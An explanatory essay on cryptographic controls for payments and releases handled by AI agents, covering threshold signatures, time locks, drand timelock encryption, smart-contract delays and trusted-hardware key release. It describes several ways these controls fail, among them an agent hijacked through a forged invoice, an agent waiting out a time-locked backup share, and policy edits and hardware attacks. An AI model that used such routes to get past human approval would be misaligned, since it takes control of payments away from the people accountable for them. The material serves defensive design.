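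A large quantum computer would break FROST because it could work out the private key from the public key. An attacker would then need no shares, so raising the threshold would not help. Replacing Schnorr is difficult because the usual alternatives are harder to split. ML-DSA, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology standardised in 2024 as a quantum-resistant signature, requires the signer to generate candidate signatures and discard any that might leak information about the key. A group of holders would have to run that test together without showing one another the discarded candidates. Quantum computers do not weaken Shamir's sharing, because its security does not depend on any problem being hard to compute. A vendor could safely keep using it to split a symmetric key for an encrypted release.

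### The payment with the agent holding one share

Suppose the company sets up a 2-of-3 threshold signature for its bank account. The agent's host program holds one share, the finance officer another, and the treasurer the third. The bank has only the group's public key.

The agent prepares the $250,000 payment and starts a signing session. It can compute its own response but needs one more, so it sends the payment record to the officer's device. If she agrees, her device responds and the bank receives an ordinary valid signature. If she is on holiday, the treasurer can respond instead. If the agent's server is down, the officer and the treasurer can sign without it.

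This is much better than giving the agent a credential that works alone. But the agent's signature adds little judgement, since the agent will normally sign whatever payment it has just prepared. An attacker who controls the agent through a forged invoice already has one of the two signatures he needs. He then needs only one of the two people to sign, and can try whichever is easier to deceive. The company may believe that two parties checked the payment when only one person did.

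A company that wants two people to approve a payment should give the agent no share of the key. The agent can still prepare the payment record and coordinate the signing session, while any two of three people sign. The delay is probably acceptable for a payment of $250,000 and wasteful for one of $40.

Each human holder's device has to check what it signs. Connolly and colleagues recommend that each holder validate the message so that she doesn't sign whatever anyone asks her to. A device that responds automatically to every signing session keeps its share secret but doesn't stop a wrong payment. An HSM that signs for any authorised caller has the same weakness.

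The bank still has only a verification gate, because an intruder on its payment server can bypass the check for a threshold signature as easily as for any other signature.

### Rules that name particular holders

A plain 2-of-3 rule treats the three holders alike, so the agent and the treasurer can pay the supplier without the officer. This makes it the wrong rule for a company whose policy requires the officer's consent.

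*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule of this more specific kind. It proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for payments that AI agents handle. Under the standard, a firm called an underwriter charges a premium and compensates the user if the agent loses the money. When an assistant agent acts for a user who has taken out this cover, releasing the user's money requires approval from the assistant and from either the user or the underwriter.

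Hua and colleagues call this a 2-of-3 rule with the agent as a mandatory signer. An ordinary 2-of-3 key would not enforce it, because the person and the underwriter could sign without the agent. Shamir's solution is to give more important holders more shares. In his example, the threshold is three shares, and a company president holds three, each vice-president two and each other executive one. Here, the dealer can make four shares with a threshold of three, then give two to the agent and one each to the person and the underwriter.

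| Who cooperates | Shares | Can they sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 2 | No |
| Underwriter and human | 2 | No |
| Agent and underwriter | 3 | Yes |
| Agent and human | 3 | Yes |

In FROST, the agent would take part as two signers. For the company's policy, the officer would get two shares and the agent and the treasurer one each, giving "officer and (agent or treasurer)". But nobody can pay if the officer loses her shares. Shamir warned that a veto of this kind can paralyse a group.

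Giving some holders more shares than others cannot express every rule. Suppose a payment must require both finance officers, *A* and *B*, or both directors, *C* and *D*, but no mixed pair may approve it. If *A* and *B* together hold at least the threshold *t*, and *C* and *D* do too, the four hold at least 2*t* shares. But *A* and *C* must hold fewer than *t*, and so must *B* and *D*, so the four must hold fewer than 2*t*, which is a contradiction. The dealer can instead split the same key twice, once into two random parts for the finance officers and once, independently, into two random parts for the directors. This method works for any list of groups that may act, although holders must keep more shares as the list grows.

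In Hua and colleagues' design, each party signs separately instead of holding a share of a split key, and a settlement system checks the signatures against the agreed rule before it releases the money. Separate signatures let the receiving system apply different rules to different amounts, remove one signer without involving the others, and keep a record of who approved what. A FROST signature looks the same whoever took part, so a company that uses it must keep its own record. With a split key, however, the receiving system needs no new software and doesn't have to be trusted to apply the rule. A split key may be the only option for a company whose bank accepts only one signature per payment.

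Whichever method a company uses, the rule has to match the authority it wants. Under the Agentic Risk Standard, an assistant and an underwriter can release money without asking the person about that release. This may be reasonable because the person has already agreed to pay the premium and accepted the terms of cover, especially as the underwriter bears the loss. This arrangement would not satisfy a company that requires an employee to approve every payment.

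### What the mathematics assumes

Shamir's proof and the security analysis of FROST both assume that an attacker obtains fewer than *t* shares and that whoever set up the key did so honestly. A dealer who secretly keeps a copy of the key can sign alone at any time, and the holders' checks won't reveal it because they only test whether the shares are consistent. Distributed key generation removes this risk but makes setup more complicated.

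The benefit of splitting a key also depends on independent custody, meaning that an event that exposes or destroys one share doesn't affect the others. A short calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that over some period each share has a 5% chance of being stolen and a separate 5% chance of being lost, independently of the other shares. Under 2-of-3, an attacker needs two or three shares. With *p* = 0.05, the probability is

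3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 0.00725

or 0.725%. The holders are blocked if two or three shares are lost, which is equally likely. Under 3-of-3, the attacker needs every share, with probability *p*³, but a single lost share blocks everyone, with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)³.

| Arrangement | Chance of compromise | Chance that lost shares block signing |
|---|---|---|
| One key, one holder | 5% | 5% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.725% | 0.725% |
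| 3-of-3 | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.116% | 0.116% |
| 2-of-3, one administrator controls two shares | 5% | 5% |

At 5%, a 2-of-3 rule makes both theft and loss of the secret about seven times less likely than a single key does. A 3-of-3 rule makes theft 400 times less likely but loss almost three times as likely. The 5% is only an illustration, but the pattern holds for other small values.

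The last row is the most worrying. If one administrator controls two of the three shares, an attacker who takes over her account can sign, and an accident that destroys both her shares prevents everyone else from signing. The company then has the same two risks it had before it split the key.

It is easy to make shares depend on each other by accident. The officer and the treasurer may have separate devices, but if the same IT department can install software on both, anyone who takes over that department's tools may be able to use both shares. Two shares in different folders of one cloud account are not independent either. A flaw in the signing program could also expose every share at once. If the chance of that is 1%, the overall risk under 2-of-3 rises from 0.725% to about 1.7%. Moving to 3-of-5 only reduces it to about 1.1%, because adding holders doesn't protect against a flaw they all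 share. Running different software on different devices would help more.

### The Ronin bridge theft

The Ronin theft of 2022 is a good example of shares that were only nominally separate. Ronin is a blockchain that the company Sky Mavis built for its game Axie Infinity, and players moved money between it and the Ethereum blockchain through a service called a bridge. Nine computers, called validators, oversaw the bridge. Ronin's *Community Alert*, the first public notice of the theft, explains that five of the nine had to approve each deposit or withdrawal. Each validator signed with its own key, so this was not a split key, but the arithmetic of a 5-of-9 threshold is the same.

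On 23 March 2022 an attacker took about $600 million in two withdrawals: 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. Fortune (2022) reported that the attacker controlled four validators belonging to Ronin and one linked to the Axie DAO, an organisation of the game's players and investors.

The fifth approval should have been harder to get than the others because it belonged to a separate organisation, the DAO. According to Halborn, a security firm, the DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf in November 2021 to help with a heavy load of free transactions. The arrangement ended the next month, but nobody revoked the permission, so an attacker inside Sky Mavis's systems could also get the DAO's signature.

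If all nine validators had been independent, each with a 5% chance of compromise, the chance of losing five or more would have been about 1 in 30,000. Because five signatures were available from one company's systems, the chance was at least that of someone breaking into that company, or 1 in 20 on the same assumption. The threshold of five was reasonable, but a temporary permission from four months earlier had undermined it, and the "5-of-9" figure didn't reflect that permission. A company that relies on a threshold should regularly list who can *use* each share, including through old delegations and support tools, as well as who officially holds it.

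Ronin discovered the theft only on 29 March, six days later, when a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether. The forged withdrawals carried valid signatures, so the bridge treated them as genuine. Independent monitoring of large withdrawals could not have prevented the first forged withdrawal, but it might have raised the alarm the same day. Ronin's *Back to Building*, a later account of the breach, said the hackers had been identified and users were getting their money back.

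### The cryptographers' lost election key

Lost shares cause less dramatic trouble, even for experts. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, a professional society for cryptographers, held its 2025 election using Helios, an online voting system that encrypts votes. Three trustees each had part of the key material needed to decrypt the result. They used threshold decryption, in which each trustee computes a partial decryption from her own key, much as in a threshold signature. Some server networks use the same technique to publish keys for timelock encryption.

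The association required all three trustees to take part, so that no two of them could secretly decrypt individual votes or learn the outcome. Then one trustee lost his private key. The other two had submitted their parts, but it was technically impossible to obtain the result without the third (IACR, 2025). The association voided the election and ran it again from 21 November to 20 December.

The cryptography worked as its users had specified. heise online's *WTF*, a news report on the episode, observed that the association had evidently considered collusion between trustees a much greater risk than locking itself out. On the 5% assumption, that choice meant a 0.0125% risk of compromise and a one in seven chance of losing the result.

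The association said it would adopt a 2-of-3 threshold and written procedures for the trustees. This is a sensible change for an election among colleagues, but it lets any two trustees decrypt votes without the third. On the same assumption, the chance of compromise rises 58-fold, to 0.725%. A national election would put far more pressure on trustees, so it might need more of them and a higher threshold, such as 4-of-7.

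If a 2-of-3 group loses one share, it needs both remaining shares to recover the secret. The holders should replace the missing share at once, which Shamir's method allows without changing the secret or anyone else's share.

The harm from permanently losing a key depends on what the key protects. The association could ask its members to vote again. If the finance officer and her colleagues lose too many shares of a signing key, the bank can verify their identities and register a new public key, and the supplier gets its $250,000 a few days late. If they lose too many shares of a decryption key, no one can recover the data unless someone has a readable copy.

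## Locking the secret until a later time

A vendor that splits the key to an encrypted software release among several people can ask them not to rebuild the key until Friday, but enough of them working together could rebuild it sooner. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, looked for ways to encrypt a message so that nobody, not even the sender, could read it until a chosen time had passed. They suggested using this for auction bids that stay sealed until bidding closes, diaries that become readable after fifty years, and a series of encrypted mortgage payments that a homeowner gives a lender in advance, each usable from the start of its own month.

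"Time-lock Puzzles and Timed-release Crypto" describes two methods. One requires a long computation to recover the key, so the sender doesn't need to trust anybody. The other relies on trusted parties who publish keys on a schedule. Software for both now exists, and blockchains offer a simpler delay that doesn't involve a secret.

### A puzzle with a fixed number of steps

Rivest and colleagues rejected the obvious way to make a slow lock, which is to encrypt the message with a short key and let the recipient try every possible key. They objected that a thousand computers can divide up the keys and finish a thousand times faster, and that a lucky solver may find the right key near the start.

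They used repeated squaring instead. The puzzle's creator picks two secret primes and multiplies them to get a public number *n*. The solver starts from another public number and squares it a set number of times, keeping only the remainder after division by *n*. With the primes 11 and 23, *n* is 253. Starting from 2, ten squarings give:

2 → 4 → 16 → 3 → 9 → 81 → 236 → 36 → 31 → 202 → 71

The third squaring gives 256, which is 3 modulo 253, and continuing this way gives 71 after the tenth. To hide a key of 100, the creator adds 71 and publishes the sum, 171, along with 253, the starting number 2 and the instruction to square ten times. Anyone who does the ten squarings can subtract 71 from 171 to recover the key. In a real puzzle, the key has at least 160 bits, so nobody can guess it, and it encrypts a message of any length.

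The creator needs to know the answer in order to hide the key, but she doesn't have to do the slow calculation because she knows the primes. She computes (11 − 1) × (23 − 1) = 220. Two powers of 2 are equal modulo 253 whenever their exponents differ by a multiple of 220. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, and 1,024 is 144 modulo 220. She therefore only needs 2<sup>144</sup>:

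2<sup>144</sup> = 2<sup>128</sup> × 2<sup>16</sup> = 36 × 9 = 324 = 71 (mod 253)

This takes seven squarings and one multiplication instead of ten squarings, so she saves very little here. But in a real puzzle with a 2,048-bit *n* and 80 trillion squarings for the solver, the creator can get the answer with a few thousand multiplications.

She must then erase the primes, since anyone who has them can use the same shortcut. A solver could try to work out the primes from *n*. That is easy when *n* is 253, but nobody knows a practical way to do it for primes that are hundreds of digits long. A large quantum computer could do it, which would let the solver open the puzzle early.

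### How a faster computer shortens the lock

Extra computers barely help with repeated squaring, because each squaring starts from the result of the previous one. Several processors can share some of the work within a single squaring of a very large number, but the gain is limited. Rivest and colleagues wrote that they knew of no obvious way to run the squarings in parallel to any large degree, but they did not prove that no better method exists.

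A faster computer does help the solver, since it finishes each step sooner. To set a delay of *T* seconds, the creator estimates how many squarings per second, *S*, the solver can do, and requires *T* × *S* squarings. If she wants a 30-day lock (2,592,000 seconds) and assumes a million squarings per second, she requires about 2.6 trillion squarings. If the solver's machine is ten times faster than she assumed, the lock lasts three days. She could require ten times as many squarings to be safe, but then a recipient whose machine runs at the speed she assumed would wait 300 days.

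The delay also begins only when somebody starts solving the puzzle. An attacker who starts at once on the faster machine could have the key on day three, while customers who start a week late on ordinary machines would get it on day 37. Rivest and colleagues thought puzzles might best suit delays of under a month, and preferred trusted parties where exact timing matters.

The best-known puzzle of this kind is LCS35, which Rivest supplied for a time capsule marking the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science in April 1999. It required about 80 trillion squarings and was intended to take another 35 years to solve. In 2017, ScienceBlogs predicted that nobody would find the solution before the planned announcement in 2033 (ScienceBlogs, 2019).

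Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved the puzzle on 15 April 2019. According to *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, an announcement by the laboratory's successor, MIT CSAIL, the computation took him three and a half years and finished 15 years earlier than MIT scientists expected. *A Programmer Solved a 20-Year-Old, Forgotten Crypto Puzzle* reported that he used a single processor core. He averaged about 720,000 squarings per second, ten times the speed needed to finish the same work in 35 years.

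A rival team led by the technology executive Simon Peffers was close behind Fabrot. According to a reader's comment on ScienceBlogs, Fabrot finished two weeks earlier but used a slower method, so the order of finishing depended on when each started. The puzzle lasted 20 years partly because Fabrot did not start until about 16 years had passed. Rivest has since issued a replacement, which is expected to take at least 15 years, according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*.

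The estimate for the time capsule was wrong by 15 years, which did no harm. But a company that used a puzzle to hold back an agent's action would depend on a forecast of the best computer any attacker could obtain.

### Encrypting to a future moment

The alternative is to have a trusted party publish the key at the set time. In one version, proposed by Rivest and colleagues, the trusted party creates a separate key pair for every future date. It publishes all the public keys immediately and each private key on its date, so a sender can encrypt to any date without contacting anyone. They calculated that, at 200 bytes per key, a list with one key per day for fifty years takes up about 3.6 megabytes. With a key every three seconds, the list would take up about 105 gigabytes.

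*tlock*, by Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, describes a system that needs no list. It uses identity-based encryption, in which any text, such as an email address, can serve as a public key once everyone knows a single master public key. In tlock, the text is a number that stands for a moment in time.

The system runs on drand, a network of servers that produces public random numbers. A consortium called the League of Entropy operates the network. The servers hold shares of one signing key. At fixed intervals, called rounds, they jointly sign the current round number with a threshold signature. That signature is also the private key for everything encrypted to that round number.

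Suppose a vendor wants to lock a software release for 24 hours.

1. The vendor's software works out the target round. The current network, quicknet, has operated since August 2023 with a round every three seconds, according to Romailler (2023), in *quicknet is live on the League of Entropy mainnet*. A day has 86,400 seconds, so 24 hours is 28,800 rounds. If the current round is 20,000,000, the target is 20,028,800.
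2. The software encrypts the release with a fresh symmetric key and encrypts that short key to the target round number. It can do both without contacting the network.
3. When the target round arrives, the servers sign its number, and the network publishes the signature.
4. Anyone who has the encrypted release can download the signature, recover the symmetric key and read the release.

The mathematics relies on an operation called a pairing. The network's private key is a number *s*, which no server holds whole, and its public key is *sG*, where *G* is a fixed public point on a curve. A hash function turns the round number into another point, *H*, and the signature on the round is *sH*. A pairing *e* combines two points into one value, and multipliers on the points become exponents:

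*e*(*xA*, *yB*) = *e*(*A*, *B*)<sup>*xy*</sup>

The sender picks a random number *r*, masks the symmetric key with *e*(*H*, *sG*)<sup>*r*</sup> and publishes *rG* with the ciphertext. After the round, the recipient computes *e*(*sH*, *rG*) and uses it to remove the mask. This works because both values equal *e*(*H*, *G*)<sup>*rs*</sup>. Before the round, an attacker sees *H*, *sG* and *rG*, but nobody knows a practical way to compute the shared value from those alone.

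For this to work, the servers must produce the same signature no matter which of them take part. drand uses BLS, a signature scheme with exactly one valid signature for each message and key. FROST would not work, because its random nonces give a different signature each time.

A single signature decrypts every ciphertext locked to its round, regardless of who created the ciphertext or who has a copy. A vendor that wants only its customers to read the release must also encrypt it to the customers' own keys.

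### What timelock encryption assumes

The servers must not collude. drand's *Security Model* explains that an attacker with a threshold of the shares can compute the signature for any future round. Such an attacker could open a lock early just as easily whether it was set for one day or twenty years. Outsiders might not notice, because the attacker could compute the signatures privately while the network kept running normally.

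The number of servers that would have to collude depends on the membership. The League has 15 independent organisations, according to drand's partner page. drand's guide *Timelock Encryption* reports that Quicknet began with 18 organisations running 22 servers. The threshold must be more than half the servers, so with 22 servers it is at least 12. drand's *Mainnet resharing ceremony* (2020) shows that the operators set the same threshold when they planned an expansion to 22 servers. Some of the 18 organisations must have run more than one server, so as few as eight could have controlled 12.

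The threshold can change whenever the members replace their shares, which the League of Entropy planned to do every quarter through the end of 2026. A company should check the current threshold before relying on the network. Replacing the shares leaves the network's public key unchanged, so existing ciphertexts still open on time. As with any refreshed key, a full set of old shares still works, so the League depends on past members having deleted their shares and on current members being honest.

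The network also has to be running when the lock is due to open. drand warns that if an attack takes enough servers offline, the network produces no new signatures until the attack ends or the operators move their servers. Locked data stays locked in the meantime, which is safer if the data would let an agent complete an unapproved action, but could be harmful if it is an urgent security update. At the end of February 2026, drand's status page showed 100% uptime over the previous 90 days.

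A permanent shutdown would be worse because the members would delete their keys, according to drand, and data encrypted to a round the network never reached could stay unreadable until a quantum computer could break the encryption. A vendor that locks its only copy of something for ten years depends on a voluntary consortium lasting that long. A time-lock puzzle avoids this problem because a solver needs only the published numbers and a computer.

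Quantum computers threaten long locks much more than short ones. An attacker could copy a ciphertext today and wait for a machine that can break it. This is a serious risk for a diary locked for fifty years, but the attacker gains nothing by doing it to a 24-hour lock, since the network will publish the key tomorrow anyway.

drand's guide argues that faster hardware has made computational puzzles ineffective, and that they waste energy. Its operators have an interest in that comparison, but LCS35 supports the point about hardware. For a delay of hours or days, a network of clocks is much more accurate than a guess about an attacker's computer.

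### Delays in smart contracts

A smart contract is a program that many independent computers run together on a blockchain. It can hold money and impose a waiting period before paying it out. People often also call this waiting period a timelock, although it works differently from the methods above.

Suppose the company keeps its supplier funds in a smart contract. The agent submits a $250,000 transfer, and the contract records the recipient, the amount and an earliest payment time 24 hours away. Until then, the contract will not release the money, and the finance officer can call a cancel function that deletes the request. After that time, the agent can call the contract again to complete the transfer.

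The contract is a verification gate whose check involves a clock. It never relies on a missing secret, and anyone can read the pending request on the blockchain. An attacker who takes over the agent's host program can't skip the check, because the other computers on the blockchain would reject a payment made too early. But an attacker who controlled most of those computers could change the rules.

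Because the request is visible, the officer can examine the exact payment while it waits. If the agent had encrypted its request to a future round, she would see only ciphertext and could not notice the wrong account number until the payment was ready to take effect.

| | Time-lock puzzle | Timelock encryption | Smart-contract delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret withheld | A decryption key | A decryption key | None |
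| What measures the time | The solver's computer | The network servers' clocks | The blockchain's clock |
| Who could finish early | Anyone with a faster machine or the primes | A threshold of colluding servers | Anyone who controls most of the blockchain's computers |
| Can someone cancel? | No | No | Yes, before payment |

A waiting period also delays good changes unless the designers exempt them. Suppose the company's contract has a bug that lets a supplier claim the same invoice twice, and any change to the contract must wait seven days. Even if the engineers write the fix in an hour, suppliers can keep making double claims until the wait ends.

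Designers can add an emergency route that skips the delay, but if that route can move money or replace the program, an attacker can use it to avoid the wait. Some blockchain projects let holders of a digital token vote on such changes, and an attacker may be able to borrow enough tokens to win the vote, take the money and repay the loan within a single transaction. The effective delay is therefore the shortest one on any route to the same result. An emergency route that can only pause payments is safer, because an attacker who misuses it can delay the supplier's money but can't take it.

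### Why the passing of time is not authority

The release condition "24 hours have passed" fails the authority premise because it becomes true whether or not the officer approves the payment. If the bank's system acts on a request as soon as it can decrypt it, the agent can encrypt its own request to tomorrow's round and wait. The company would then pay the wrong account even though the cryptography worked correctly.

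A time lock should be used to delay an action that someone has already authorised. In Rivest and colleagues' example, a homeowner authorises each mortgage payment when she creates it, and the lock only controls when the lender can use it. The finance officer could likewise sign the supplier's payment on Monday and lock the signed order until Friday.

drand (2023), the announcement of timelock encryption on the network, suggests a use in which this distinction is easy to miss. The owner of some bitcoin encrypts the private key to a future date and gives the ciphertext to his heirs, so that they can collect the money if he dies. But the lock opens on that date even if he is alive. To keep control, he has to move the money to a new key before the date and give his heirs a new ciphertext.

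Companies usually want one of three rules about time. Each needs a different tool.

Either kind of time lock can prevent early use, though the puzzle gives only an approximate date. A bank can also refuse to process a payment before the date in the signed record, which is simpler and works well if the company trusts the bank's computers.

Encryption can't enforce an expiry date, because a key still works after the date has passed. Once a key is public or someone has decrypted a file, no later event can remove the copies. The company therefore has to rely on the expiry time in the signed record and on the bank's clock. A key holder can also refuse to sign after the deadline, but that doesn't cancel a signature she has already given. Protected hardware with a trustworthy clock could enforce the same refusal.

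drand's signatures can't replace that clock. A device that sees the signature for Friday's round knows that Friday's round has arrived, assuming the servers are honest. It does not know that Saturday has not arrived too, because an attacker can withhold Saturday's signature and show it Friday's. Published signatures can therefore prove that it is late enough to act, but they can't prove that it isn't too late.

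Encryption alone also can't enforce a rule that a secret opens at a set time unless someone objects. Decryption needs only the ciphertext and the key, and an objection changes neither. An attacker who has both can decrypt on a computer that never receives the objection. Enforcing the rule requires a party that still has to act after the deadline and that checks for objections first. This party can be a smart contract, a bank or a person who holds a share of the key.

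Silence counts as consent even in a well-built objection period. That is reasonable only if someone able to object sees the action in time and can get the objection through. A 24-hour delay on the Ronin withdrawals would have expired five days before anyone noticed the theft. An attacker could also submit the payment the evening before a long holiday, or hide it among hundreds of harmless requests sent to the officer.

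### Combining a delay with a withheld share

A company that wants to require both a set date and a person's decision can split the key between a time lock and that person. Suppose the key to the encrypted release is 1011 (a real one would have at least 128 bits). The vendor's build system picks a random value of the same length, 0110, and compares it with the key digit by digit, writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. The result is 1101. The random value and the result are the two parts, and either one alone is a random string that reveals nothing about the key. Comparing the two parts by the same rule gives back 1011.

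The build system encrypts one part, 0110, to the round for Friday at noon, gives the other part, 1101, to the release manager, and deletes its own copies of the key and both parts.

| | Release manager withholds her part | Release manager supplies her part |
|---|---|---|
| Before Friday noon | Locked | Locked |
| From Friday noon | Locked | Readable |

Her silence now counts as refusal, so if she is ill on Friday, the release waits. Under an objection period, it would have gone ahead. An agent that has the ciphertext gains nothing by waiting. However, the agent must have no access to the build system, because with a copy of the original key it would need neither part.

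When she supplies her part matters too. If she hands it over on Monday, the release will open on Friday even if someone finds a dangerous fault on Wednesday. She should keep it until Friday, use the delay to check for problems, and then decide whether to supply it.

This method does not suit a payment, because the shares would belong to a signing key that can authorise many payments. A share encrypted to Friday's round is available from Friday onward to anyone who has the ciphertext. For the supplier's $250,000 payment, it is better for the officer's device to keep her share and refuse to sign until the waiting period ends.

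A time-locked backup share can remove the need for human approval once it opens. Suppose the company uses a 2-of-3 key. The agent holds one share, the officer holds another, and the third is encrypted to a round 30 days away in case the officer loses hers. For the first 30 days, the agent can't sign without her. On day 30 the third share opens, and the agent can sign alone. An attacker who controls the agent only has to keep a copy of the ciphertext and wait.

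The company could renew the arrangement every few weeks by issuing new shares and locking a new backup for another 30 days. But the agent would still have its old share and the old locked backup, which together give the same private key once the backup opens. To be safe, the company would have to create a new key each time and have the bank stop accepting the old one before the old backup opens. It would be simpler to give the third share to the treasurer.

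## Releasing the secret when a condition is proved

A time lock opens on its date even if the release manager has found a dangerous fault in the software. She can instead use a sealed condition, which releases the key to the encrypted software only if a stated test passes, such as a check that she has signed that exact version.

In systems companies use today, protected hardware or a cloud service holds the key and checks whether the condition is met. This check may include verifying a mathematical proof. Cryptographers have also defined a kind of encryption in which the proof itself decrypts the ciphertext, so nobody has to hold the key. It is not practical for general conditions.

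### Sealing a key to one program

A processor with a trusted execution environment (TEE) can encrypt a secret so that only one program on one chip can read it:

1. The processor computes the program's digest, as it does for attestation. This digest is called the measurement.
2. The processor combines the measurement with a secret value inside the chip to produce a sealing key.
3. The program encrypts its data with the sealing key and stores the ciphertext on the machine's ordinary disk.

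When the same program next starts, the processor produces the same sealing key and the program can decrypt its data. If an intruder changes one line of the program, the processor produces a different key and the data stays encrypted. Sealing is therefore a missing-secret gate against an intruder who controls the operating system and the disk.

The processor tests only which program is running. The vendor has to write the rest of the condition into the program, for instance by making it decrypt the release only after verifying the release manager's signature on the release's digest. If that check has a bug, the processor will still give the program its sealing key.

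A security fix also changes the measurement, so the fixed version can't read what the old version sealed. Some processors can seal to the publisher's signing key instead, which lets every version from that publisher read the data. The publisher could then issue a version that reads the data without the check.

### How a cloud service releases a key to an approved program

Sealing suits a single machine. With many servers, the vendor needs a service that holds the key elsewhere and releases it to any machine running the right program. Amazon Web Services (AWS) documents such an arrangement using its Key Management Service (KMS), which holds customers' keys, and Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated environments inside rented servers. The vendor could encrypt the release key so that only KMS can decrypt it.

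1. *Measure the program.* The vendor computes the digest of the approved enclave image, which AWS calls PCR0, and writes it into the policy for the KMS key.
2. *Sign the measurement.* On the server, the enclave obtains a signed attestation document from AWS's platform. The document contains the digest of the running image and a public key whose private half stays inside the enclave.
3. *Compare it with the policy.* The enclave sends KMS the document and a request to decrypt the release key. KMS verifies that the document came from a genuine enclave and compares the two digests. It refuses if the document is missing or the digests differ.
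4. *Release the key.* KMS decrypts the release key, encrypts the result with the enclave's public key and sends it back. The server that hosts the enclave passes on the reply but can't read it.

The condition takes only a few lines of the policy, as in this shortened example from AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves*:

```json
"Condition": {
  "StringEqualsIgnoreCase": {
    "kms:RecipientAttestation:ImageSha384": "9fedcba8...ef99"
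  }
}
```

A customer can easily add these lines without gaining much protection. If the customer doesn't write a key policy, AWS creates one that gives the customer's whole account full access to the key, including permission to decrypt. Permissions in a policy add up, so a new statement that allows the enclave to decrypt doesn't stop an administrator from decrypting without an enclave. For coverage to hold, the customer also has to remove the general permission.

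Anyone who can edit the policy can replace the approved digest with another program's digest. Even if the vendor designed the release so that no single engineer could unlock it, one engineer with permission to edit the policy can unlock it in a few minutes.

### Releasing a key or using it once

After step 4, the enclave has the release key in readable form. As with rebuilding a split key, this is acceptable for a software release but not for a bank signing key. The hardware should use a bank signing key internally and output only one signature.

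KMS can require an enclave's attestation for five operations, which cover decrypting data, deriving or generating keys, and generating random numbers, but not signing. To restrict a bank signing key to an approved program this way, the company would have to store the key as ciphertext and let the enclave decrypt it. The enclave could then sign any number of payments until it shut down, and the company would depend on the enclave's program to sign only the approved ones. An HSM that checks the officer's approval internally and returns one signature exposes much less, because a copied signature is valid for only one payment record. An agent may still be able to misuse a key that never leaves the hardware, as the next section discusses.

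Limiting a key to one use also requires a record of whether it has been used. To keep that record through a restart, an enclave must store it outside, typically as a sealed file on the host's disk. The host can't read or alter the file, but it can replace it with an old copy. Suppose Monday's file lists the approval for invoice INV-2207 as unused. On Tuesday the program in the enclave signs the payment and marks the approval as used. An attacker can then restart the program with Monday's file and get it to sign the payment again.

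Security engineers call this a rollback attack. The usual defense is a hardware counter that can only go up. The program stores the counter's value in each file and rejects any file with an older value. Limits on wrong PIN attempts need the same protection, since an attacker who can reset the count can keep guessing. For payments, the bank's own list of processed numbers is a simpler defense because the attacker doesn't control the bank's disk.

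### Attacks on trusted hardware in 2025

Attested release assumes that the manufacturer designed the chip correctly and protects its signing keys, that the firmware has no exploitable flaw, that nobody can roll back the counters, and that no attacker can get physical access to the machine. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on server memory that showed how much attested release depends on keeping attackers away from the hardware.

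The first two, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked against an older generation of Intel server processors. Intel acknowledged that both could be used to attack assets protected by SGX, its older kind of TEE, including SGX's attestation keys. The third, TEE.fail, affected newer machines, which Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists as the 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6. According to SecurityWeek, TEE.fail also defeated the newer technologies that Intel and AMD use to protect whole virtual machines, and therefore the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors, which relies on those virtual machines.

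The TEE.fail attack takes about three minutes but requires both physical access and control of the operating system's kernel, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025). Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to resist physical attacks, and SC Media reported that neither company planned a fix.

These attacks matter little to a company worried about its own agent, because a program can't physically tamper with hardware in a data centre. They matter more when the design should also stop the machine's owner.

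Losing an attestation key is especially serious because it affects more than the machine that held it. An attacker who has the key can sign a statement that the approved program is running on genuine hardware while he runs something else. A remote party that checks only the signature and the digest will then send him the secret. He could extract the key from a server he bought himself, so guards at the vendor's data centre wouldn't help. The vendor can reduce the risk by accepting attestations only from machines it has registered. With Nitro Enclaves, AWS signs the attestation, guards the building and runs the key service, which makes forgery by outsiders harder but leaves the customer trusting one company for all three.

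Another defense is to split the secret among TEEs from different providers. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI*, propose this for a market in which AI agents represent an inventor and an investor inside protected hardware. The hardware gives the investor the invention only if both agents accept the deal, and otherwise deletes it. They calculate how valuable an invention can be before providers would profit from stealing it together. If it takes *k* providers to rebuild the secret, each breach has a probability *p* of detection, and each provider pays a penalty *C* if caught, the limit is

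*kC* × (1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>) / (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

With three providers, a penalty of $1 million and a 50% chance of detection, the limit is $21 million. With a 1% chance of detection, the limit falls to about $92,000, which is less than the supplier's payment. (An inequality one step earlier in the paper implies a different limit, but this formula is right if detecting any one breach exposes the whole group.) A provider that attacks its own server in private may well have a low chance of detection, so the $21 million limit is optimistic for the attacks of 2025.

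### Checking a proof that a rule holds

A gatekeeper often has to confirm a fact about data it shouldn't see. A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data that make it true. An honest prover can always convince the verifier, and a dishonest one has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted.

Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built a system in which a trading agent proves that a client's order is within a $10 million limit without disclosing its size. Suppose the order is for $7.35 million, or *v* = 735,000,000 cents. The agent's proving software picks a random number *r* and publishes a commitment:

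*C* = *vG* + *rH*

*G* and *H* are fixed public values of the kind that Schnorr signatures use. The random *r* hides the amount, and the prover can't later claim that *C* stood for a different amount.

The verifier subtracts *C* from 1,000,000,000 × *G*. This gives it a commitment to the difference between the limit and the order, here 265,000,000, without revealing *v*. The prover then shows that the order and the difference both lie between 0 and 2<sup>32</sup> − 1. For an order of $12.5 million, the difference would be negative. Modular arithmetic would turn it into a number with more than 70 digits, so no valid proof could place it in that range.

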